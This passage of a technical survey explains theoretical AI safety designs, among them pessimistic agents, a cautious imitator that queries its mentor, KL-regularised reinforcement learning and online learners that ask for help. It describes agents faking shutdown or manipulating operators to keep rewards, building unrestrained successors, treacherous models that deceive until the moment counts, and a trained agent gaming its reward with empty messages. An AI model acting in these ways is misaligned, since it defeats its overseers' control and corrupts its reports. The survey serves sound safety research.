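The optimizing policy plans as if it would never have to hand over to a mentor, so in its own calculations it gains nothing by preventing a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older idea for making an agent accept a shutdown button by having it plan as if the button did nothing.

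Such an agent would not spend resources on disabling the button. But it might learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap an agent that ignored it. It could then pretend to shut down, or try to gain influence over the operators to protect its future rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen have not proved that their override is more robust, but they expect it to be, because the agent's own predictions trigger it without anyone having to notice a problem and press a button.

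The override also applies only to the agent that contains it. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs. If a mentor later took control of the original, the mentor might be unable to stop the successor.

The safety theorem offers some protection, since creating an unrestrained successor is an event. If a short program could recognise that event, the optimizing policy would not be the first to cause it. But the agent might build a successor by writing and running ordinary software, which its mentors may do every day. A program that distinguishes a dangerous successor from a harmless script could be very long, and L would have to grow exponentially with the program's length. Ebtekar and Cohen list mechanisms to prevent unsafe successors as future work.

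### Replacing the ideal predictor with a trained one

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because no program can compute its beliefs exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate this kind of prediction well enough to allow a practical version. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, October 2026) analyzes in theory whether an agent with a learned predictor would still defer to its mentor at the right times. Neither paper tests a trained system.

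Suwandi studies episodes of fixed length and finds that errors in the predicted probabilities can change the predicted value by up to L + 1 times their size. The learned agent and the ideal one are certain to agree on whether to defer only when the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than this amount. A cautious designer can raise the threshold by the same amount to ensure that the learned agent defers whenever the ideal one would.

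With L = 2²⁰, however, an error bound of two in a million raises the threshold from −1 to above the highest possible value, 1, so the agent always defers. To guarantee a smaller error with Suwandi's bound, the predictor would have to come within about 10⁻¹¹ bits per episode of the ideal one, even if its training data covered every relevant plan perfectly. The bound gives a sufficient condition that may not be necessary, so a less accurate predictor might still work, but this analysis could not guarantee that.

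A predictor can also be accurate on average but make large errors in rare situations. If a situation arises in one training episode in a million, the predictor's error after it can be a million times its average error over a whole episode. Suwandi shows that this factor is unavoidable, which is a problem for an agent whose safety depends on recognising unusual moments.

Planning makes matters worse because the agent seeks out whatever its model overrates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices, and its model is wrong about only one sequence. The model predicts that this sequence gives a reward three times in four, but the true rate is one in four. With 20 choices, random training data would contain the sequence about once in a million episodes, so the model's average error would be less than a millionth of a bit. The agent still picks that sequence when it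 plans, because the model predicts a higher reward for it than for the others, which give a reward half the time.

A designer also has to decide what the agent should expect when a hypothesis stops making predictions. Suwandi's models always predict something, but the ideal prior includes programs that can stop. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that an agent can treat the missing probability either as a chance of death or as ignorance. A common choice is to treat it as death, with zero reward from then on. Zero is the worst result when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it is better than −L, so an agent that expects −L may prefer death. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative.

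Even if the learned agent always deferred at the right times, it might be unsafe the rest of the time. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse. Both have an expected value of 1/2, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing the first. A tiny error makes the learned agent prefer the second. If the agents defer only when the expected value is 0 or below, neither asks for help, so in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails.

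The example shows that we can't certify a practical version merely by checking that it calls the mentor whenever the ideal agent would. However, the example depends on a tie, and the ideal agent would fail just as badly in the other world. Suwandi does not present it as a counterexample to the Golden Handcuffs theorem, which has its own assumptions.

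## An imitator that asks when its models of the mentor disagree

An agent that maximizes reward has a motive to try things its mentor never would, and only extreme pessimism keeps the last two agents from doing so. The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) lacks this motive because it has no reward to maximize. It tries only to choose each action as often as its mentor would, and it asks the mentor when it is unsure how often that is.

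### Using the lowest plausible probability

Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator has a list of mentor-models and updates their probabilities only on steps where the mentor acts. Before each step it ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.1 and four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. The imitator keeps the first two, since 0.3 is more than a tenth of 0.9. It drops the third, since 0.09 is less than a tenth of 0.99, and drops the fourth for the same reason.

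The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the probability left over. In this example, a driver can brake or steer:

| | Brake | Steer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

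The imitator asks the mentor with probability 0.3. If both models gave each action a probability of one half, it would choose between the actions at random and not ask, because the models would agree on the mentor's policy even though that policy is random.

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models' probabilities. If one model gave accelerating some probability, the imitator would sometimes accelerate, even if the other model ruled it out. The cautious imitator never does so on its own, because it uses the lower of the two probabilities, which is zero.

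### Why the world does not have to restart

Earlier theorems about imitation divide time into episodes that start afresh, because one error can take an imitator into situations its mentor never met, where it is likely to make more errors. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda compare restarting to giving a driver a new car after every crash. Their example of a setting that can't restart is a sales representative's relationship with a client.

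The imitator doesn't need restarts, or even a model of the environment, because it only has to predict the mentor. Each mentor-model gives probabilities for the next action after any history, including histories that have never occurred. If the imitator's own actions lead to a new situation where the remaining models disagree, it is likely to ask the mentor. Models that predict the mentor's answer badly lose probability, and entering a new situation does not restore it. This limits the total error over a single endless run.

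The theorems require the mentor's true policy to be on the list, but the list can be infinite. It can include, for instance, every policy that a program can compute in linear time.

### How often it asks

Let w be the prior probability of the true mentor-model, |A| the number of actions and θₜ the probability of a query at step t. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θₜ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

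s = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³.

The cube appears because the proof bounds the squared disagreement between models on steps where the mentor acts, and those steps occur with probability θₜ, which adds a third factor.

The probability of a query therefore goes to zero, but the number of queries may grow without limit, as with the pessimistic agent. If θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in a million steps. In general, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3), which is sublinear.

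A second theorem states that the true model always stays among those the imitator keeps, with probability at least 1 − α/w. To keep the risk of losing it to at most 1%, α must be w/100, and s then grows roughly as 1/w⁴. The table shows how long the bound on queries stays above one per step, and so gives no information, assuming two actions and one step per second.

| Prior probability of the true model | α for a 1% risk | Time until the bound is informative |
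|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 30 years |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 16,000 years |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 150 million years |

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. As with the pessimistic agent, one remedy is to let the mentor act alone at first, which helps most if many models make different predictions early on.

In the paper's one simulated example, the imitator asked for help far less often than the bound allows. It worked for a travel agency, choosing four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for three clients, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each client wanted each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible mentor-models. A client would quit if the evidence for some other set of probabilities became more than a hundred times stronger than the evidence for the right one. With α = 10⁻¹⁴,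 the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients made requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the requests. If all the models start out equally probable, the theorem's bound becomes informative only after about 10⁵⁰ steps.

### How much likelier a bad event becomes

Keeping disasters rare matters more than imitating each action closely. In the driving example, suppose the first model is true, so the mentor steers with probability 0.3. The imitator steers on its own with probability 0.3 and queries with probability 0.3, and the mentor then steers in 30% of those queries. The total probability of steering is therefore 0.39, or 1.3 times what it would be with the mentor in control.

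As long as the imitator keeps the true model, no action is more than 1 + θₜ times as likely as it would be if the mentor acted alone. These factors multiply across steps, so ten steps like this one could make some sequence of events almost 14 times as likely, but each factor approaches 1 as queries become rarer.

The main safety theorem turns this into a bound for any event that can happen within t steps. Let q be its probability if the mentor acts throughout. Let p be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge while the true model stays in the set. Then

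p ≤ t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s/(27q).

The proof derives this from a more readable inequality:

p ≤ q · exp((t²s/p)^(1/3)).

If the mentor would never cause the event, q is zero and so is p. The only remaining risk is losing the true model, which happens with probability at most α/w. The imitator protects against everything the mentor never does, without anyone having to list those things.

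The bound is very weak for events that the mentor rarely causes. Even in the most favourable row of the table, over 1,000 steps, the mentor's probability of causing an event would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ to guarantee that the imitator's probability is below 1%. A real imitator may do much better than this, because the proof has to allow for events that happen only in rare runs with far more queries than expected.

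The theorem also assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. A client who behaves differently after learning that a machine made the recommendation would violate this assumption.

### Models that are right until it matters

Cohen also announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The title refers to the worry that a learning system might contain a hypothesis that pursues its own aims. Such a hypothesis could predict the mentor perfectly until a false prediction would do great harm. The imitator guards against this by asking the mentor whenever its plausible models disagree.

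In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where the imitator has to ask many questions. There are N equally likely hypotheses about a mentor who never acts at random, and N decisions. On one decision, nobody knows which, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the correct answer. The imitator can't tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as 1/w, as it did for the KWIK learner looking for one exceptional input.

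Cohen agreed and said the bound in the paper was worse, but thought such neatly spaced disagreements were implausible. A single ordinary observation would probably rule out half the serious candidates, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the number would depend on how probable the treacherous models are compared with the true one. Christiano thought a treacherous model might well be 100 bits shorter than the true one, which would make it 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to compute the truth and also work out when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it.

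Kosoy proposed a rule that requires fewer questions when there are two actions and the mentor never acts at random. It assumes that the harmful hypotheses have a combined prior probability of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ. The predictor asks the mentor only if the remaining hypotheses predict different actions and the total probabilities for the two actions differ by no more than ε. Each early question removes about half the remaining probability, and each later one removes at least one hypothesis. The total is about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or 20 for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. Christiano accepted this count but doubted that anyone could keep ε/δ small.

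In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, and they think all six are flawed. One of the arguments is by Christiano, and another is about deceptive models.

### Staying close to a learned imitation

Developers often want a system that does better than the people it learned from. With language models, they commonly train a model to predict human text, then reward it for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from the original predictor. Cohen and colleagues examine this method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

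The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent with policy π and a base policy β, this is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

summed over the possible actions or, for a whole lifetime, over sequences of actions. Its unit is the nat. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent do with certainty something the base policy would do once in about 22,000 attempts. If the base policy would never do it, no finite budget is enough.

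This gives good protection if the base policy is the mentor. But a learned imitation may give a small probability to something the mentor never does. Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button and the imitation presses it once in a thousand times. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the mentor. Training ensures that the imitation gives enough probability to what the mentor does, but not that it gives zero probability to everything else.

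New situations make the problem worse. Suppose a robot has imitated a night watchman for years when the first power cut happens. Every model of the watchman has a counterpart that behaves identically until then and afterwards maximizes the robot's reward. Like the false copy of the world in the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, this counterpart fits the past equally well. A Bayesian imitator with a prior favouring short programs must therefore give such models some probability, and the agent can follow them for a limited penalty.

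Cohen and colleagues prove that, after any unprecedented event E, some policy with nearly the highest possible value has a divergence from the imitator, in bits, below

K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K is again the length of the shortest program, U is the quantity the agent maximizes, v is the value the policy must exceed, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The term K(vξ) is hard to interpret and may be large, but the mentor's good character does not appear in the bound. The agent can imitate faithfully until something simple and new happens, and only then use its budget.

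The false copy of the world made the pessimistic agent cautious, whereas a false copy of the mentor gives this agent permission.

More training data barely helps, because it can only make the remaining unprecedented events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL with total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies assign differently, doesn't help either. Even if the agent knew the mentor's policy perfectly, an allowed distance of 0.01 would let it give a 1% probability to a catastrophe the mentor would never cause.

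### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's base policy. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, and the agent received that score, between 0 and 1, as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. The team trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

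With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and many of them fit into one conversation. The agent used most of its budget early on to start this pattern. After that, staying silent used little of the budget, because Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success.

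Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the unmodified teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. It rated the unmodified teacher as more complex or unpredictable in 96% and 71% of the pairs, respectively.

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one human conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." So the 10-nat agent had probably moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the imitation. They also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty messages stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

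The experiment shows that a learned predictor can make a simple, unhelpful pattern easy to adopt. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and a silent teacher is far less serious than a catastrophe.

### Staying close to an imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the base policy instead. As long as the imitator keeps the true mentor-model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. The agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the mentor, so keeping the first divergence within a budget keeps the second within it too. If the mentor would never press the button, the agent can't either, even in a new situation.

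The agent must also be allowed to ask the mentor for help. In the driving example, the imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.7, so an agent that always chose for itself would use at least 0.36 nats on such a step. With a budget of 20 nats, it could take at most 56 such steps. If the models had no actions in common, every action would have a probability of zero and the agent could only ask.

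An agent can stay close to the mentor and still exaggerate the mentor's rare behaviour. If it can diverge from the mentor by 10 nats, it could always do something the mentor does once in 22,000 attempts, whether that is a success or a mistake. The mentor therefore has to avoid the catastrophe completely.

### What imitation gives up

The imitator on its own isn't designed to surpass its mentor. It never works out which action is best, and it learns to reproduce the mentor's errors as well as its skill. Adding a reward and a KL budget allows some improvement, which Cohen and colleagues describe as decently superhuman performance, but the budget excludes good plans that no mentor would ever try. Readers on LessWrong objected that the method works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One pointed out that people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have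 taken some of the steps towards it.

Both versions also depend on realizability, and without it they can fail in the same way as Kosoy's delegating agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that no computational model will match a real mentor exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator is safe if the best available approximation of the mentor is safe, but they have not proved it.

The assumption is easier to satisfy when the imitator has to model only the mentor. Cohen points out in the forum post that a complete model of the world would have to include the computer that runs it, whereas an imitator can be larger than the mentor it models.

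Nobody knows how to compute the ideal imitator efficiently, so the language-model experiment did not include one. A small group of separately trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar rule to a fixed group of generative models. In its strictest setting, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that output divided by the models' average. For the two driving models, one attempt produces braking with probability 0.4, steering with 0.3 and no answer with 0.3, as in the table. Allowing three attempts reduces the chance of no answer to 2.7% but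 raises the probability of braking to about 0.56, which is more than the second model gives it. If the second model is the true one, the algorithm no longer has the property that made the imitator a safe base policy.

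## An online learner that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

The imitator asks for help when its models of the mentor make different predictions, so its safety depends on having the right models and sensible probabilities for them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first posted in 2024, Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe an agent that instead measures how far its situation is from earlier ones in which it saw the mentor act, and asks if none is close enough. This agent needs no model of how the world responds to its actions, and it can work in a continuous space where no situation ever recurs.

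### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each of T steps, the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action that a fixed policy πᵐ assigns to x. An adversary chooses the inputs and may base each choice on everything the agent has done so far.

The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all the steps gives the probability of surviving them all. This holds even if the dangers at different steps are related, because each payoff is conditional on the agent having survived the earlier steps.

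The agent never observes a payoff. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend without crashing learns that nobody was coming, but not how likely a crash was. The mentor's answers are therefore the agent's only feedback.

Regret compares the logarithms of two survival probabilities, one for the mentor's actions and one for the agent's:

R = ln ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ln ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

The agent's chance of survival is then the mentor's chance multiplied by e⁻ᴿ, where R is the agent's regret. If the mentor would survive the whole run with probability 0.99, the agent survives with probability 0.98 when its regret is 0.01, 0.90 when it is 0.1, and 0.36 when it is 1.

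Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal. When risks are small, R is roughly the sum of the extra risks the agent takes. With an ordinary regret bound of √T, that sum could reach 1,000 over a million steps. The average extra risk per step would then be 0.001, but the agent's chance of survival would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead require the total regret to go to zero.

Plaut and colleagues explain in the follow-up paper that the total extra risk shrinks as the horizon T grows. Within a single run, the total cannot shrink as the step t increases. But from its first step, an agent that will run for a billion steps requires a closer match with earlier situations than one that will run for a million, so its total risk is smaller even over the longer run.

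The logarithm also keeps regret informative when even the mentor is unlikely to survive. A mentor who survives each step with probability 0.999 has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. If regret were the difference between the mentor's and the agent's survival probabilities, it would be close to zero however recklessly the agent behaved. With the logarithm, regret depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the agent must still do about as well as the mentor to keep regret low.

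The theorems assume that the mentor's payoff never falls below some fixed positive number. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that this number should be close to 1 in high-stakes work, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should use AI for the job.

Both survival probabilities refer to the inputs that the agent itself meets. Suppose the agent drives onto an icy mountain pass where even the mentor would crash half the time. From then on, the agent and the mentor are equally likely to survive, so the regret is zero unless the payoff for turning onto the pass already included the danger ahead. The extension to Markov decision processes in the next section deals with this problem.

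### Carrying an answer over to a similar case

Local generalization lets the agent use the mentor's answer for one input x′ when it meets another input x. Formally, there is a number L such that, for any two inputs and at every step,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The left side compares two actions in the same situation x, namely what the mentor would do there and what the mentor did in x′.

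Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on X-rays. Suppose the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot, and the agent now sees one of 3.1 mm with the same density and location. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the new spot is at most 0.001 riskier than doing whatever the mentor would do.

They offer several reasons to accept local generalization. Research in psychology and education suggests that people transfer knowledge between similar cases all the time, and this ability seems fundamental to intelligence. The assumption also follows from a more familiar one, that the risk of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, if the mentor always picks the safest action. Moving from x′ to x can make the action the mentor took at x′ riskier by at most L times the distance, and can make the best alternative safer by at most the same amount, so local generalization holds with 2L in place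 of L.

The agent only has to find the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant input in its memory. It does not have to know L or how the n numbers encode its situation.

The method's weakness is that it needs this distance to reflect danger. Suppose the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm. Ignoring the 3.1 mm spot may then be a serious mistake, even though the two spots are almost the same size. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place them far apart. It would, but whoever supplies the distance would then have to know where the risk jumps, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn from its mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. It is an open question whether existing detectors even measure a suitable kind of distance.

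One candidate is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents pieces of text. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which an agent labels embeddings by either calling an expert, at a penalty, or guessing without feedback. The inputs are drawn independently from a single distribution, which is an easier setting than one where an adversary chooses them. Similar wording would be a poor guide to danger in high-stakes decisions, because two prescriptions that differ only in the position of a decimal point might have nearly the same embedding even though only one might be fatal.

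### Why similarity is not enough

Even a perfect measure of distance is not enough for an agent to both survive and stop asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this using two actions and inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They divide this range into f equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

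Both actions are safe at the edges, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without a sudden jump in risk. The loss from taking the wrong action at a point x is L times the distance to the nearest edge. Any point where the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge, so it is at least as far from x as the nearest edge, and local generalization holds.

Now take a million steps, 1,000 sections, L = 1 and 100 queries. The queries can reach at most 100 sections, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the coin toss in another. In at least 900 sections, the agent can therefore only guess. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent picks the wrong action for about half of them. A wrong action has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, on average, so the agent's chance of surviving is roughly

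(1 − 1/4,000)^450,000 ≈ e⁻¹¹²,

or about one in 10⁴⁹. The mentor, who always takes the safe action, is certain to survive.

With 1,000 queries, the agent could ask once in every section and never make a mistake afterwards. But the adversary could then cut the line into 2,000 sections, and at least half of them would remain unexplored. The agent would choose wrongly about 250,000 times at an average risk of 1 in 8,000, so its chance of survival would be about e⁻³¹. The adversary can't make the sections too narrow, though, because the wrong action is less dangerous in a narrow section. With a million sections, an agent that never asked would have an 88% chance of survival.

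The general theorem covers every algorithm whose share of queries goes to zero. If Q is the largest expected number of queries across all the worlds the algorithm might face, the algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order L√(T/(Q + 1)). This bound grows without limit because Q/T goes to zero. So even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of survival in some worlds goes to zero as the horizon T grows.

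### Simple policies and smooth inputs

In that proof, the mentor's policy could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of coin tosses. The agent has a better chance if it knows that the mentor follows a simple rule, and learning theory has two standard measures of how simple a class of rules is.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, policies with a single cut-off ignore every spot below a certain size and refer the patient to a specialist for every spot above it. A cut-off can produce either action for one spot, but with two spots of different sizes, no cut-off ignores the larger and refers the patient for the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1. The coin-toss patterns on 1,000 sections have a VC dimension of 1,000.

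The Littlestone dimension of a policy class measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers, the learner sees the correct action after every step, and some policy in the class must fit all the correct actions. For a class of 10,000 policies, the dimension is at most 13, by the halving argument used for the majority vote in the KWIK section.

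The Littlestone dimension is infinite for cut-offs on a continuous line. The adversary shows the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie and declares the learner's answer wrong. That leaves half the range, and the adversary can repeat this forever.

To do so, the adversary has to place the inputs ever more precisely, and an assumption called smoothness rules this out. Inputs are σ-smooth if the chance that the next one lands in any given region is at most 1/σ times the region's share of the whole space. If σ is 0.1, then after 20 halvings the remaining range is about a millionth of the original, and the adversary can hit it with a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000.

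The main theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows. It also requires that this class have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. These are the standard conditions for learning when mistakes are recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that any policy class that is learnable under those circumstances is still learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic, provided the agent can ask for help.

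### A weighted vote and a distance check

The class of policies may be infinite, so the agent first replaces it with a finite list that approximates it closely, and gives every policy on the list the same weight. A small number ε controls how cautious the agent is. Each step then goes as follows:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), the agent makes a training query. It takes the mentor's action and reduces the weight of every policy on its list that would have chosen differently.
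2. If it does not make a training query, it draws one policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
3. The agent searches its memory for inputs where the mentor took that same action. If the nearest of these is within a distance of ε^(1/n), the agent takes the action.
4. If none is that close, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the input together with that action.

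The weighting scheme is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm from 1997. Hedge normally receives the correct answer after every step, but here the training queries supply only a random sample of those answers.

The third step counts only inputs where the mentor took the action that the drawn policy proposes. Suppose the mentor has ignored a 3 mm spot and referred a patient with a 9 mm one, and the drawn policy now proposes ignoring a 9.1 mm spot. The 9 mm case is close in size, but it is no evidence that ignoring the new spot is safe. The closest spot that the mentor ignored is 6.1 mm smaller, so the agent asks.

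### How often it errs, and what each error costs

The proof bounds the regret by multiplying the number of times the agent departs from the mentor's action by the extra risk of each departure. Hedge limits the number of departures to the order of Tε. The distance check limits the extra risk of each one to Lε^(1/n), by local generalization.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, this gives about 100 mistakes in one dimension with a million steps, L = 1 and ε = 0.0001. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total regret is at most about 0.01.

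The agent needs both Hedge and the distance check. Without the distance check, Hedge would still make its 100 mistakes, and any of them could be fatal. An agent that skipped Hedge and always copied the mentor's answer from the nearest stored input would run an extra risk of at most 0.0001 at each step, but over a million steps its total regret could reach 100.

A smaller ε makes mistakes fewer and less severe, but requires more queries. Plaut, Zhu and Russell choose ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and a number of queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). As T grows, the total regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero.

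The table shows these rates for a million steps, still without constants and logarithms. The third column is for a mentor who would survive with probability 0.99.

| Dimensions n | Regret | Agent's chance of survival | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 98% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 93% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 59% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 39% | 97% |

Both rates get worse as the number of dimensions grows, because the agent has to cover the space with examples and the number of small regions to cover grows exponentially with the dimension. In ten dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to 10% only after 10⁴² steps. An X-ray image has far more than ten pixels, so a practical agent would need an encoding that describes each image with very few numbers and still preserves the information relevant to danger. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting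 the agent with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of queries.

In one dimension, training accounts for most of the queries, 100,000 in a million steps. The distance check adds relatively few. Sometimes the drawn policy proposes the mentor's action, but the agent asks anyway because no stored input with that action is close enough. Any two such inputs with the same action must be more than 0.0001 apart, so only about 10,000 fit on the line for each action.

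If the drawn policy proposes the wrong action, the agent may ask repeatedly near the same point. For example, it may keep proposing to ignore spots of about 9 mm, which the mentor refers every time. The spacing argument does not limit these queries, but they happen only when Hedge is wrong, which happens a limited number of times.

For single cut-offs on a line, with uniformly random inputs and L = 1, including the constants raises the number of mistakes the proof allows from 100 to about 1,390 and the regret bound to 0.14. If the mentor's chance of survival is 0.99, the agent is then guaranteed only an 86% chance of survival, while it still asks on about 11% of steps. In general, the regret bound also grows in proportion to the VC or Littlestone dimension and, for smooth inputs, to 1/σ. For more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action, which multiplies the bounds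 by the number of actions.

Computation is also an obstacle, because the algorithm has to go through a whole list of policies at every step. In the same example, the list that approximates the cut-offs can have 410,000 entries. For a class with a VC dimension of 2, the limit is about 170 billion. Plaut, Zhu and Russell hope to avoid this with methods others have developed for ordinary online learning. A later version of the algorithm makes fewer queries, of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), although its stated regret falls more slowly.

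### Horizons and kinds of danger

The agent must know T in advance, because ε depends on it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mention a standard workaround, restarting the algorithm with twice the horizon each time it reaches the end. The share of queries still goes to zero, but the total regret does not, because it includes the risk from the first short run. A designer can keep it small by making the first run long. In one dimension, a first run of a million steps followed by endless doublings gives a total regret of about 0.05, if one again ignores constants and logarithms.

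The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. A single run therefore satisfies the regret bound for every kind of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. An agent that reads X-rays is protected against missing a tumour and against missing a fracture, although nobody told it about either. The pessimistic agent also needed no list of dangers, but it had to be more pessimistic for every extra bit needed to describe a danger. The agent here needs no extra caution for complicated dangers, as long as the distance between inputs reflects all of them.

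### Simple policies without local generalization

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the theorem needs local generalization even though it already requires the mentor's policy to be simple. Without local generalization, the result fails even when the inputs are uniformly random and the mentor's policy is as simple as "take action 1 inside one interval and action 0 everywhere else". The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 2.

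Suppose again that there are a million steps, 1,000 sections and 100 queries. The mentor takes action 1 in one randomly chosen section and action 0 everywhere else, and any action that differs from the mentor's is immediately fatal. The agent has at most a 10% chance of asking in that section. If it never asks there, about 1,000 inputs will land in the section, and an agent that takes action 0 wherever it has not asked will die at the first of them. An agent that tries action 1 in one of the 900 or more unexplored sections will almost certainly pick the wrong one and die. Either way, its chance of dying is about 90%, and with suitable numbers of sections this chance approaches 100% as the horizon grows.

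This is the KWIK learner's search for one exceptional input, except that a wrong guess is fatal. Hedge would do well here by the usual standard, because a policy that always takes action 0 is wrong only about once in a thousand steps. Local generalization would make those errors survivable, because it limits the extra risk of the wrong action to L/2,000 in such a narrow section.

### When an adversary can place inputs exactly

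Plaut, Zhu and Russell leave open whether an agent can succeed when the mentor's class has a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, and the adversary can choose inputs without any smoothness condition.

For single cut-offs on a line, an example of such a class, one algorithm does work against any adversary. It divides the line into short intervals, or buckets. The agent asks the first time an input falls in a bucket and repeats the answer for later inputs in that bucket. After a fixed number of inputs, it splits the bucket in half and asks in whichever half does not yet contain an answer.

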